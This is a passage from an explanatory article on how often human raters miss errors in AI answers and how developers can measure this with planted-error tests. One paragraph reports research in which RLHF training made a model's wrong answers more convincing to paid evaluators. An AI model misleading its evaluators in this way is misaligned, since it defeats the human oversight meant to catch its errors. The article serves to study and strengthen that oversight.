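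Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised this to 80.6% (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%). In a later round, when the same pool of workers had more practice, individuals reached 82.7%.

These figures sound far better than a detection rate of 5% or 38%, but they measure something else. Overall accuracy mixes the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in proportions that depend on the prevalence, p:

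accuracy = p × d + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

If a fifth of the sentences were inaccurate, workers could reach 75.1% accuracy by catching 50% of the errors and wrongly flagging 19% of the accurate sentences. They could also reach it by catching 90% of the errors and wrongly flagging 29% of the accurate ones. Approving every sentence without reading it would give 80% accuracy.

The workers spent about 2.4 minutes checking each sentence. At that pace, checking the four-sentence bean answer would take almost ten minutes, and comparing it with a second answer might take twenty. The degree-holders in Wu and Aji's experiment spent about two minutes on each pair of answers.

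Paying for accuracy made little difference. Jain and colleagues offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their sentences right. On a set of difficult sentences, accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a gap that chance could explain.

#### The same answers with and without a search

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) split 560 people in the United States into three groups to test whether searching helps people spot errors. Everyone rated nine AI-written answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Three answers were correct, three had minor errors and three had major ones. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw three Google results for each question, and the third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of it.

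| Average accuracy rating | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without a search, people gave answers with major errors an average rating in the middle of the scale. Search results lowered the ratings of answers with major or minor errors. Running the search themselves also made people trust correct answers more, which suggests they weren't just becoming more suspicious of everything. People still rated answers with minor errors above the middle of the scale, even though about nine in ten search results contained a correct answer.

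This result doesn't give a detection rate either, because an average of 3.01 could mean that all the raters were unsure, or that half recognized the answer as wrong and the other half believed it.

The third group had no choice about searching, but raters at work do, and they may not search when it matters. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who got an ordinary AI answer checked right and wrong answers at rates that did not differ significantly. Participants checked wrong answers more often only when the display included certain kinds of estimates of the AI's uncertainty. In Zheng and colleagues' main experiment, participants could open the sources behind every answer but did so for fewer than half of the answers.

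### Comparing the results

The table sets out what each study of raters can and can't tell someone who needs a detection rate.

| Study | Raters | Errors | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji | 377 crowdworkers, 20 degree-holders | Planted factual errors | None (relative ratings) | None |
| Hosking and colleagues | Crowdworkers, asked to look facts up | The AI's own factual errors | At most 21% (9% if assertive, 57% if cautious) | Unknown |
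| Zheng and colleagues, pilot | 21 online participants | Planted factual errors | 5% | Unknown |
| Zheng and colleagues, main experiment | 180 online participants | Planted breaches of a requirement | 38%, or 30% after questions | Unclear (change requests include taste) |
| Friedman and colleagues | 24 professionals | Planted wrong conclusions | 25% to 54% | 19% to 29% |
| Jain and colleagues | 475 online workers with web search | The AI's own factual errors | None (75% to 83% overall accuracy) | None |
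| Nahar and colleagues | 560 online participants, some with web search | Planted factual errors | None (average ratings) | None |

Non-expert raters caught errors that a reader can find on the page at rates close to, or somewhat above, the 25% to 34% for journal reviewers. This is a weak result, because the raters' texts were 200 words or fewer, while a manuscript runs to many pages. For factual errors, the two available figures are at most 21% and, in a pilot, 5%, both below the reviewers' rates. These figures are shaky, but they matter most for labels about factual accuracy.

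The overall accuracy in Jain and colleagues' experiment is the main reason to think non-experts could do better. But their workers only had to establish whether one sentence was true. A rater who compares two whole answers for helpfulness, style and truth at once has a task more like that of Wu and Aji's crowd.

None of these experiments set out to test omission errors, so there is no figure for how many raters would miss the pressure canner.

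Detection rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, RLHF made wrong answers more convincing even to evaluators with a financial reason to be careful. The 35 people who judged question-answering earned $3 for each correct verdict and $1.50 for each wrong one, and didn't know which version of the model had written an answer. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore be too high for the next version, particularly if developers trained that version on ratings from similar people.

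## Why errors are missed, and what the misses do not prove

A low detection rate can come from failures at any of four stages, and each calls for a different remedy. In the bean answer, the rater may not know that home-canned beans can cause botulism, may know it but not think of it while reading, may not check the instructions because they look fine, or may notice that something is wrong but not report it.

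| What went wrong | How a tester can tell | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The rater lacks the knowledge | The rater can't answer a direct question about the fact | Raters who know the subject, or a source to consult |
| The rater has the knowledge but doesn't apply it | The rater answers the direct question correctly but still passes the error | Judging one statement at a time |
| The rater never checks | Short reading times, no searches, unopened sources | More time, or a list of what to check |
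| The rater notices but doesn't report | The rater mentions the error when asked later, or was less confident about the faulty item | Confidence ratings, and a chance to correct an answer |

### When the rater lacks the knowledge

Testers can ask raters directly what they know, but the answers may be misleading if the raters have already read the errors. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) found that people who overlooked an error in a question were more likely to repeat it in a later quiz. A rater who knew that Appert published in 1810 might say 1850 after reading the bean answer, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the rater had never known the date. It's safer to ask a couple of weeks before the test, or to ask other people from the same pool.

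People often miss errors they know enough to catch. In research that the psychologist Lisa Fazio describes in The Conversation, participants read stories that mixed true statements with false ones, such as that Saturn is the largest planet, and decided whether each sentence contained an error. They caught about 30% of the errors, although they knew enough to catch at least 70%. Of every 100 errors, they therefore missed at least 40 despite having the relevant knowledge, and at most 30 because they lacked it. The share missed through ignorance would be much larger for an answer about heart medicine, since these stories tested general knowledge.

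### When the rater knows better

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the ark, most people say two, even though they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the *Moses illusion*. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in 1981, using four such questions. Although participants knew the relevant facts and had been warned that some questions might be faulty, they answered about half of the faulty ones as if nothing were wrong.

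Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, repeated the experiment with 200 online workers and 40 questions, half of them faulty. The instructions warned that some questions were impossible to answer, and every question included the option "This question can't be answered in this form." Participants still answered 53% of the faulty questions as if they contained no error. Afterwards, they answered direct questions about the facts, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the ark, and got 73% right. When the researchers excluded questions about facts a participant didn't know, the average share of faulty questions that people fell for dropped only from 54% to 52%.

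Financial incentives didn't help much either. In a later experiment, some students could earn up to €12, winning 30 cents for each correct answer and losing 30 cents for each wrong one. They fell for 8.1 of the 20 faulty questions on average, compared with 9.6 among students who had nothing at stake. Jain and colleagues' bonus for fact-checkers had a similarly small effect.

#### Why people overlook what they know

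In *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) examined possible explanations for why people miss errors. One is that people notice the error but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant to ask. If so, ignoring errors should take more effort than pointing them out, but people who had to ignore them were faster and more accurate than people who had to point them out. Another is that people skip the wrong word, but they spent at least as long reading it when they missed the error as when they caught it. A third is that the right fact doesn't come to mind easily enough. However, participants who studied the facts beforehand answered faster and knew more, but didn't catch more errors.

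The remaining explanation is *partial matching*. Readers compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it if the fit is close enough. They often accept a question about the animals Moses took on the ark because Moses, like Noah, is a biblical figure, but hardly anyone accepts the same question about Nixon. If the same process applies to AI answers, plausible errors are the most dangerous. A reader who knows that Appert published in 1810 might accept 1850 as the date but would probably reject 1350.

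Kamas and colleagues also tested whether people get better at catching errors when that is their only task. One group of students answered questions while watching for faulty ones, and another only labeled each question as faulty or normal. The second group correctly labeled 62% of the faulty questions, compared with 40% in the first, but it also labeled 11% of the sound questions as faulty, compared with 5%. The second group was mainly more willing to call a question faulty. Once the researchers accounted for false alarms, the two groups did not differ significantly in their ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones.

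Pointing to the exact word helped, but only modestly. Printing the wrong word in capitals reduced the share of errors people missed from 34% to 25%, and some of that improvement came from a greater readiness to object. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* found a similar trade-off with a hard-to-read font, which helped people catch faulty questions but made them worse at answering sound ones. A remedy that raises the detection rate may therefore have made raters more suspicious without making them more accurate, and checking for this requires testing them on copies without errors too.

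#### Experts overlook errors too

In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) asked biology and history graduate students questions from both fields and told them to watch for errors. One question was "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) Students missed fewer errors in their own field than in the other, but they still missed some, even when the errors were bolded and underlined.

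This helps explain why journal reviewers can miss errors that they would recognize at once if someone pointed them out. It also limits what a developer can expect from hiring raters who know the subject, because they won't always use the knowledge that would let them catch more errors. Slowing down isn't a dependable fix, at least for listeners. When Fazio and colleagues played slower recordings of the stories, people became more likely to repeat the false statements later. Having readers act as editors, or judge each sentence separately, did help.

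### When the rater never checks

Some errors produce no visible sign, so people may see no reason to look further. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people supervised an AI coding agent whose work sometimes contained "silent" defects. Participants were often highly confident after missing one, and seeing the previous round's outcome didn't correct their confidence. Those who found a defect tended to spend longer on the task.

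Participants looked more carefully after something had obviously gone wrong. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but this vigilance seems to fade within a single task. A rater who has just seen an absurd answer may read only the next one more carefully than usual.

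Raters can also miss an error because they check the wrong thing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), apparently describing the same experiment, says that the 36 participants missed defects because they ran generic checks instead of ones that could have exposed them. Similarly, a rater could look up whether Appert was a confectioner, find that he was, and approve the bean answer. A search log would show that this rater had checked part of the answer, but not the part about canning.

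#### Reading colored by the conclusion

Readers may check less carefully when they like a text's conclusion. Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) tested this with an invented trial of antibiotics for people having joint replacements or spine operations. Every patient received a dose before surgery, and half received antibiotics for another 24 hours. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the researchers chose a question on which both results would matter equally to patient care. They planted the same five subtle errors in the same places in both versions.

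The 210 reviewers had agreed to take part and knew that a test manuscript might arrive within a year, but not which one it was. Those who read the positive version found an average of 0.41 of the five errors (8%), and those who read the no-difference version found 0.85 (17%). The reviewers recommended publishing 97% of the positive manuscripts and 80% of the no-difference ones.

Each reviewer received one of the versions at random, so a difference in knowledge is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers of the positive version must have checked less, applied less of what they knew or kept more of their doubts to themselves. The experiment can't show which, because it recorded only what reviewers wrote. An answer that confirms what raters already believe may have the same effect on them as a positive result had on the reviewers, much as an assertive tone does. A test should therefore include errors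 in answers that raters will want to agree with.

The language of a text may also affect whether reviewers catch its errors. Riis, one of the researchers behind the two invented Scandinavian manuscripts, told Science News that reviewers missed more of the planted errors in the English version than in one in their own language. They also rated the English version as stronger. English may have made the study seem more important, or reviewers may have found errors harder to spot in a foreign language.

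### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarized in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching a series of displays missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Training doesn't remove the problem, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible too.

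*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a labeling task. Students labeled images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous, after being told how common the cancerous cells would be. When these made up 10% of the images, the students missed 51% of them. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

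This trade-off suggests that rarity mainly changes how much evidence people want before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe this as a consistent finding across visual search studies. People may also search less. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each display when targets are rare.

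These experiments all used images, but Bottoms and colleagues found a similar effect in text. They varied how many of the questions in a Moses-type test contained an error, and people caught errors more often when errors were more common. So a planted-error test in which half the answers are faulty will probably overstate the share of errors the same raters catch at work, where perhaps one answer in twenty is faulty.

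The size of this overstatement may depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only if they learned after each answer whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people became more willing to report the rare category. Raters who seldom learn whether they were right may therefore be less affected. However, Epping's students missed half of the rare cells without any feedback during the main task, though they knew how rare the cells were.

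Feedback can also help reduce misses. In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues worked with a medical labeling platform that mixes in images with known answers to give workers feedback. Only 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. Workers missed fewer of those images when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did.

### Missing information

Partial matching does not apply to an omission, because there is no wrong word to match. A reader who is asked about Moses has at least read the wrong name, whereas the bean answer leaves out the pressure canner altogether. To notice that it is missing, a rater has to think of what a safe answer would contain and compare the two.

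The best evidence that this is hard comes from real manuscripts. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of randomized trials in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies, meaning places where the report left out information it should have included. Reviewers in the BMJ and emergency medicine experiments found 25% to 34% of the errors that researchers had planted. The comparison is loose because nobody planted the omissions, and reviewers may have considered some of them too trivial to mention. A proper experiment would remove a necessary fact from some copies of a text and falsify the same fact in others.

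The remedy is to give raters a list of what an answer must contain, so that they no longer have to think of the missing item themselves. Someone who knows the subject has to write that list.

### When the rater notices but doesn't report

People who fall for a Moses question often sense that something is wrong. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, had 100 people answer within five seconds while memorizing a pattern, then state their confidence. Average confidence was 90% for correct answers to sound questions but 72% for wrong answers to faulty ones. With unlimited time to reconsider, participants raised their accuracy on faulty questions from 20% to 36%.

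A form that offers only "correct" and "incorrect" doesn't record such doubts. If raters also gave a confidence rating, a developer could send low-confidence items to a second rater. This wouldn't catch every missed error, because a rater who is 72% sure is still fairly confident.

Habit can also interfere with reporting. When targets are rare, people get used to answering "nothing here" and sometimes give that answer too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct their last response. A button for returning to the previous item would be easy to add to a rating tool.

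#### Three fatal flaws and no more

The main objection to the journal experiments is that reviewers had no reason to list every error. Greenhalgh, a professor of primary health care at Oxford, reviewed for the BMJ the paper with eight planted weaknesses, without knowing that it was a test. In a letter published years later, Greenhalgh recalled telling the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to take a closer look if the editors wanted more, but they never asked. Greenhalgh suspected that many other reviewers had also written a quick paragraph to get the paper rejected and gone back to work.

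Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers in their own trial may also have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper. They also mention that some reviewers searched the literature and discovered that the papers came from published articles. A few of these reviewers assumed that the papers must be good, while others guessed that someone had tampered with them and looked harder. Schroter and colleagues concluded that such effects weren't large enough to invalidate the results.

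Reviewers who recommended acceptance reported the fewest errors. In Baxt and colleagues' experiment, they named 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% for those who rejected the paper. Schroter and colleagues also found that reviewers who didn't reject a paper reported fewer errors. This is the opposite of what we would expect if early stopping were the main reason for the low rates, because reviewers who recommended acceptance had no fatal flaw to stop at. The rejecting reviewers may still have seen errors they didn't list. But many reviewers missed serious errors for some other reason, since nobody who had spotted several fatal flaws would recommend publication.

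The BMJ counts support the same conclusion. Reviewers reported about two of the eight planted flaws on average, so that short review beat the average if Greenhalgh's three flaws were all planted ones. At least half of the reviewers reported two or fewer, and 16% reported none. A few of these may have stopped after listing serious flaws that weren't planted, which the researchers wouldn't have counted.

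Baxt's figures allow a rough estimate of how much early stopping could explain. Only the 117 reviewers who rejected the paper had a clear reason to stop. Suppose they named 72% of the errors they had noticed, which is the share that Zheng and colleagues' participants named in a different task. They would then have noticed 39.1 / 0.72 ≈ 54% of the major errors, and the average for all reviewers would be

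(15 × 17.3% + 67 × 29.6% + 117 × 54.3%) / 199 ≈ 43%

instead of 34%. On this assumption, early stopping accounts for about 9 of the 66 percentage points that reviewers missed. The true figure could be higher, because nobody asked these reviewers what they had left out. But to bring the average up to even 60%, the rejecting reviewers would have to have noticed more than 80% of the errors and kept quiet about half of those.

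Experiments with a single error in each faulty item avoid this problem, because raters have nothing left to list after the first error. Friedman and colleagues planted one error in each faulty answer, and their professionals still caught only 25% to 54% of the errors.

A reviewer who stops early can report few errors and still reach the right verdict. About three quarters of the untrained reviewers in the Schroter trial correctly recommended rejecting the second and third papers, although they named less than a third of the major errors. Noticing one major error can be enough reason to reject a paper. If a paper has nine, and a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing each one independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%. If an AI answer has only one major error, the chance of noticing it is 30%.

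## How to run a planted-error test on your own raters

Detection rates depend so heavily on the raters, the errors and the style of the answers that a developer can't safely rely on a rate from a published experiment. To measure how well its own raters detect errors, the developer needs verified answers, errors to plant in them, clean copies, and people to score the raters' reports.

### Preparing the answers

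The tester starts with answers that are correct and complete. Specialists can either correct real answers from the AI system, which keeps its usual length and confident tone, or write new ones. New answers are easier to verify because the writer can note a source for every statement, but they may not read like the answers raters see at work. Since tone affects how many errors people report, corrected answers are usually the better choice. A second specialist should check each answer independently, because the first will probably miss something.

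Raters shouldn't already know the text. For *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* (2017), Wong, Strowd and colleagues planted ten errors in each of five published papers and had trainee neurologists review them. They chose papers several years old so that few trainees would have read them. That precaution doesn't help if raters can search the web, because pasting in a sentence may bring up the original, so it is safer to use answers that have never appeared online.

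#### Choosing the errors

The best source of errors is a list of mistakes the AI system has actually made, which specialists can compile by checking a sample of its answers. Inventing errors is quicker, but they may not be the kinds the system makes. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers to test AI reviewers, and they acknowledge that their error types may not match those in real papers. They had an AI model propose each edit and kept only those that passed an automatic check. A tester can save time in the same way, but a specialist should still confirm that every edit makes the answer wrong.

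Raters must also be able to find the error. In another test of AI reviewers, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors and left the contradicting evidence in the manuscript. For example, one edit changed a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but not in the results. With a short answer about beans, the evidence is usually outside the answer, so the tester should check that a rater could find the right fact with the tools and time available. Errors that fail this check can stay in the test if the AI system actually makes them, but the tester should count them separately, because more careful reading won't catch them.

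Before seeing any results, the tester grades each error by its consequences (major or minor) and by how conspicuous it is. Zubeldia and colleagues grade conspicuousness as subtle, clear or blatant. Among their numerical errors, a subtle one changes the second decimal place and a blatant one makes percentages add up to more than 100. The missing pressure canner in the bean answer is major but inconspicuous, and a test without errors like that would miss the most dangerous cases. Conspicuousness grades can be compared only within one type of error, since a blatant misquotation may still be harder to notice than a subtle arithmetic error.

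Some of the errors should be omissions. Wong and colleagues created their errors by breaking reporting guidelines, which list what a medical paper has to contain. For the bean answer, the tester can similarly leave out a step that official canning instructions require. To test whether omissions are harder to notice than false statements, the tester can make two faulty copies of the same answer, one that leaves out the pressure canner and one that claims boiling water is enough, and show each to different raters.

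#### How many errors, and how many clean copies

Zubeldia and colleagues spread up to 12 errors for each paper over three copies, because they thought a few errors per copy would be closer to a real paper. For answers of a few sentences, one error per copy is the simplest choice. With several, raters might stop after finding the first, or finding it might make them suspicious of the rest of the answer. Using one error per copy takes more work, since every planted error needs its own verified answer or at least its own copy. Real errors also tend to cluster, so a tester might add a few answers with several errors and report those results separately.

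Each answer also needs a clean copy, which goes to raters who haven't seen the faulty one. Clean copies should contain harmless edits, such as one true phrase in place of another. Otherwise, any awkwardness from editing will appear only in the faulty copies, and raters may react to that instead of the error.

If half of the copies are clean, the tester learns about detection and false alarms equally fast. But an even split probably overstates how often raters catch errors in their usual work, where errors are rarer. Using a realistic prevalence of 5% would solve this, but raters would have to read 4,000 answers to see 200 planted errors. Hiding the test in work that raters are already doing would require less extra reading.

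### What to tell the raters

A tester can tell raters to look for errors, tell them only that some items are tests, or tell them nothing. The first approach measures what raters can find when they are looking for errors, while the other two come closer to measuring what they find during normal rating.

Instructions may matter more than knowing about the test. That knowledge made no detectable difference to the BMJ's reviewers, whereas the AI reviewers in Alharbi's experiment found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check numbers and claims. People may respond differently, but a tester can find out by running the test twice, once with the raters' ordinary instructions and once after telling them there are errors to find. If raters caught 30% of errors the first way and 50% the second, better instructions might recover up to 20 percentage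 points, and the remaining misses would need a different remedy.

For routine use, the fairest option is to tell raters that some items are tests, but not which ones. They then know they are being monitored but still have to treat every item as real.

### Hiding test items in ordinary work

Data-labeling projects routinely mix in items with known answers, mainly to catch careless workers. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* explains how the company's platform does this. Workers first take a quiz made up entirely of test questions. Those who pass move on to real work, where the platform inserts more test questions at intervals the project's manager chooses. The manager also sets a minimum accuracy, and the platform can remove workers who fall below it and discard their work.

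Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends using 50 to 100 test questions per job and making them look the same to workers as the rest of the data. Each worker sees each question only once, so a small pool soon runs out.

A planted-error test can use the same test-question tools with different settings. Workers who get a test question wrong normally see the right answer and an explanation, which is good training but changes the ability being measured. Appen's "Hide Answer" setting prevents this and keeps workers from learning that the item was a test. Appen also describes "secret" test questions that don't affect a worker's score, so people don't lose work over errors that nearly everyone misses. Suppose half of the test items contain an error and raters have a detection rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. The average rater then judges (30% + 85%) / 2 = 57.5% of the items correctly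 and would fail a 70% threshold.

A high pass rate on ordinary test questions doesn't show that raters can detect errors. Appen advises making questions easy enough for anyone who follows the instructions, and its platform pauses a job if too many workers miss and contest them. This is reasonable for catching careless workers, but it tends to remove the questions that most people get wrong, which are the ones a developer worried about missed errors needs.

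#### Test items for preference labels

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that test items for preference labels should look like ordinary items and have answers that are known with certainty. They picked pairs of responses where a reward model was most confident about which was better. In an experiment with 90 annotators, they compared these pairs with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option." Annotators who got every test item right were more accurate on the remaining items than those who didn't, and the gap was larger with the realistic pairs than with the obvious checks.

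Planted errors avoid a problem with test items chosen by a reward model's confidence. The model may be confident that people prefer an answer because they overlook its errors, and a rater can then score well by overlooking the same errors.

The tester should pair the faulty answer with a different correct answer to the same question, not with its own clean copy, because the one difference between the two copies would stand out. Other raters should see the clean copy paired with that same correct answer. If the clean copy wins 60% of its comparisons and the faulty copy wins 52%, the error lowered the answer's win rate by 8 percentage points. That figure measures how much the error affects training labels, but not how many raters noticed it, so the form should also include a box where raters can say what is wrong.

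#### When raters recognize the test

Workers sometimes learn to spot test items. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) note in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that this happens when the pool of test items is so small that questions repeat. Checco, Bates and Demartini found in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who could identify test items spent more time on them without neglecting the rest. So the ordinary labels may be no worse, but the measured detection rate will be too high. A large pool helps, as does retiring items after a while.

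Workers can adapt to a test without recognizing individual items. Liu and colleagues analyzed a scheme in which workers earn a bonus for passing. If a worker's effort stayed fixed, the variance of the pass-or-fail outcome would shrink exponentially with the number of test items, n. But workers who are sure to pass can reduce their effort until passing is no longer certain. Accounting for this, Liu and colleagues found that the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 items to 100 cuts it by a little more than half. If test items carry no bonus or penalty, raters have no such reason to aim for the pass mark, which is another argument for leaving those items out of the score.

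Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that each rater's number of test items should be the square root of the number of labels they provide. A rater who labels 400 answers would get 20 test items. If ten of those contain an error and 5% of ordinary answers do too, the test raises the share of answers with errors only from 5% to about 7%, so raters still work under nearly normal conditions. Twenty such raters would encounter planted errors 200 times in total.

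### Scoring the reports

Before anyone reads the raters' reports, the tester writes a key stating what counts as finding each error. For the missing canner, the key might accept "these need pressure canning" or "boiling water won't prevent botulism" but not "seems unsafe" or "needs more detail." Alharbi fixed the key in advance and counted an error as found only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong. Without a fixed key, scorers may become more generous as they read reports that almost mention the error.

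Two people should score every report independently, and a third should settle their disagreements. Alharbi used an AI judge, then re-scored 63 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 92.1% of them. Zubeldia and colleagues used three AI judges, who were unanimous in 93.5% of cases, and sent uncertain cases to a judge with access to the full paper. Agreement far below these rates suggests that the key is unclear. High agreement isn't enough, since two scorers can be equally lenient.

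One way to check for lenient scoring is to mix in raters' reports on copies without the planted error and ask the scorers whether each report mentions it. Every "yes" is a scoring mistake, because those raters never saw the error. The scorers shouldn't know which reports these are or, if the test compares groups such as trained and untrained raters, which group each rater belongs to.

Raters' objections to clean copies need a separate check, because some may be right. Zubeldia and colleagues sorted such objections into real problems, false positives and ambiguous cases. Appen's platform lets workers contest a test question. If the manager then corrects the answer, the platform updates the scores of everyone who got that question wrong.

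### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose raters find 60 of 200 planted errors. The detection rate is 30%, but another 200 errors of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could plausibly be. The Wilson formula for it, with p for the share found, n for the number of errors and z = 1.96, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

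With p = 0.3 and n = 200, this becomes (0.3096 ± 0.0642) / 1.0192, or about 24% to 37%.

The simpler formula many people use, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here but fails in small tests. If none of 20 raters reports the missing canner, it gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which implies certainty that no rater ever would. The Wilson interval is 0% to 16%. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested both methods on simulated data and recommend Wilson or a Bayesian alternative. Even with 100 observations, the simpler formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

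The table shows how the interval narrows when raters find 30% of the errors.

| Planted errors | Found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 20 | 6 | 15% to 52% |
| 50 | 15 | 19% to 44% |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% |
| 200 | 60 | 24% to 37% |
| 800 | 240 | 27% to 33% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted errors. Ten errors are too few to compare individual raters, since someone who finds three of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. The same formula works for false alarms. If raters mark 30 of 200 clean copies as wrong, f is 15%, with an interval of about 11% to 21%.

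### Many raters, few errors

These intervals assume 200 separate errors, each shown to one rater. A tester might instead write ten errors and show them all to 20 raters, which also gives 200 chances to find an error. But the ten errors may be unusually easy or hard, and adding raters doesn't correct for that. In the extreme case, where either all the raters find a given error or none do, the 200 results count as only ten observations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains this effect for groups of related test questions.

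Most tests fall somewhere between the extremes. Suppose the numbers of raters who found the ten errors were 18, 12, 10, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The total is 60, so the detection rate is again 30%, and on average six raters found each error. To calculate a standard error that takes the grouping into account, the tester subtracts 6 from each number, squares the results, adds them up, takes the square root and divides by the 200 chances:

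√(12² + 6² + 4² + 2² + 1² + 3² + 4² + 5² + 5² + 6²) / 200 = √312 / 200 ≈ 8.8 percentage points

Ignoring the grouping would give a standard error of 3.2 points instead of 8.8, and a 95% interval of about 24% to 37%. Accounting for the grouping widens the interval to about 13% to 47%. Even this is probably too narrow, because Bowyer and colleagues found that the correction for grouping doesn't go far enough when the sample is small.

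A planted-error test needs enough raters as well as enough errors. With only three raters, one unusually careful person can raise the whole result, however many errors each rater sees. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between AI models using real ratings of social media comments. They found that 500 ratings seemed enough to tell two models apart on accuracy if they ignored that the same people had rated whole batches of comments, but that they needed 2,500 if they accounted for it.

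If a planted-error test is meant to measure an average detection rate, it is better to divide a fixed number of ratings among many items than to have several people rate each one. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends one rater per item for machine translation, so that the ratings cover as many different items as possible. Pandita and colleagues instead suggest getting more people to rate each item, but they worked with judgments of safety and offensiveness. People legitimately disagree on those, and measuring that disagreement takes many opinions about the same item. A planted-error test doesn't need to measure it because each planted error has a known answer.

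Still, writing and checking 200 errors takes a lot of work. A compromise would be to write 50 errors and show each one to four of the 20 raters. If the errors varied in difficulty as much as the ten above, the interval would be roughly 21% to 39%, ignoring differences between the raters. Showing each error to several people also helps identify the kinds that nearly everyone misses.

Resampling can account for variation among both errors and raters. A computer draws a new set of errors and a new set of raters at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the detection rate. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The tester should record an identifier for the rater with each rating so that the computer can resample raters. Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow when samples are small.

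### Estimating the errors nobody planted

You can also use planted errors to help estimate how many natural errors a set of answers contains. This method, *error seeding*, comes from software testing. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills, who borrowed it from methods for counting fish and other animals. A biologist releases marked fish into a lake, catches a sample and estimates the population from the share of marked fish in the catch.

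Here the tester plants errors in ordinary answers that nobody has fully checked. Suppose raters find 8 of 20 planted errors and also report 12 natural ones, which specialists confirm are real. If raters found 40% of the planted errors, they presumably found about 40% of the natural ones too:

12 / (8/20) = 30 natural errors

So about 18 natural errors remain undetected. If the set contains 100 answers, at most about 30% of them have a natural error, and fewer do if some have several. This gives the tester a rough idea of how common natural errors are, which a test on verified answers can't provide.

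The estimate is imprecise when there are few planted errors. If raters find 8 of 20 planted errors, the interval for their detection rate is 22% to 61%. If they also find 12 natural errors, the total number of natural errors could be from about 20 to 55. That range doesn't include the effect of chance on how many natural errors they found. The Air Force report gives an example with 80 natural bugs and 20 planted ones. A debugger finds 25 bugs, six of them planted, which gives an estimate of 63 natural bugs. If five of the 25 had been planted, the estimate would have been 80. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* has a larger example, in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. The estimate is 300 real faults, with a range of only about 270 to 345.

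#### When planted and natural errors differ

The calculation assumes that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. If planted errors are easier to find, the estimate of natural errors is too low. Suppose raters find 40% of the planted errors and 12 natural ones, which gives an estimate of 30 natural errors. If they found only 20% of the natural errors, there were actually 60. If planted errors are harder to find, the estimate is too high. If the same raters found 60% of the natural errors, there were only 20.

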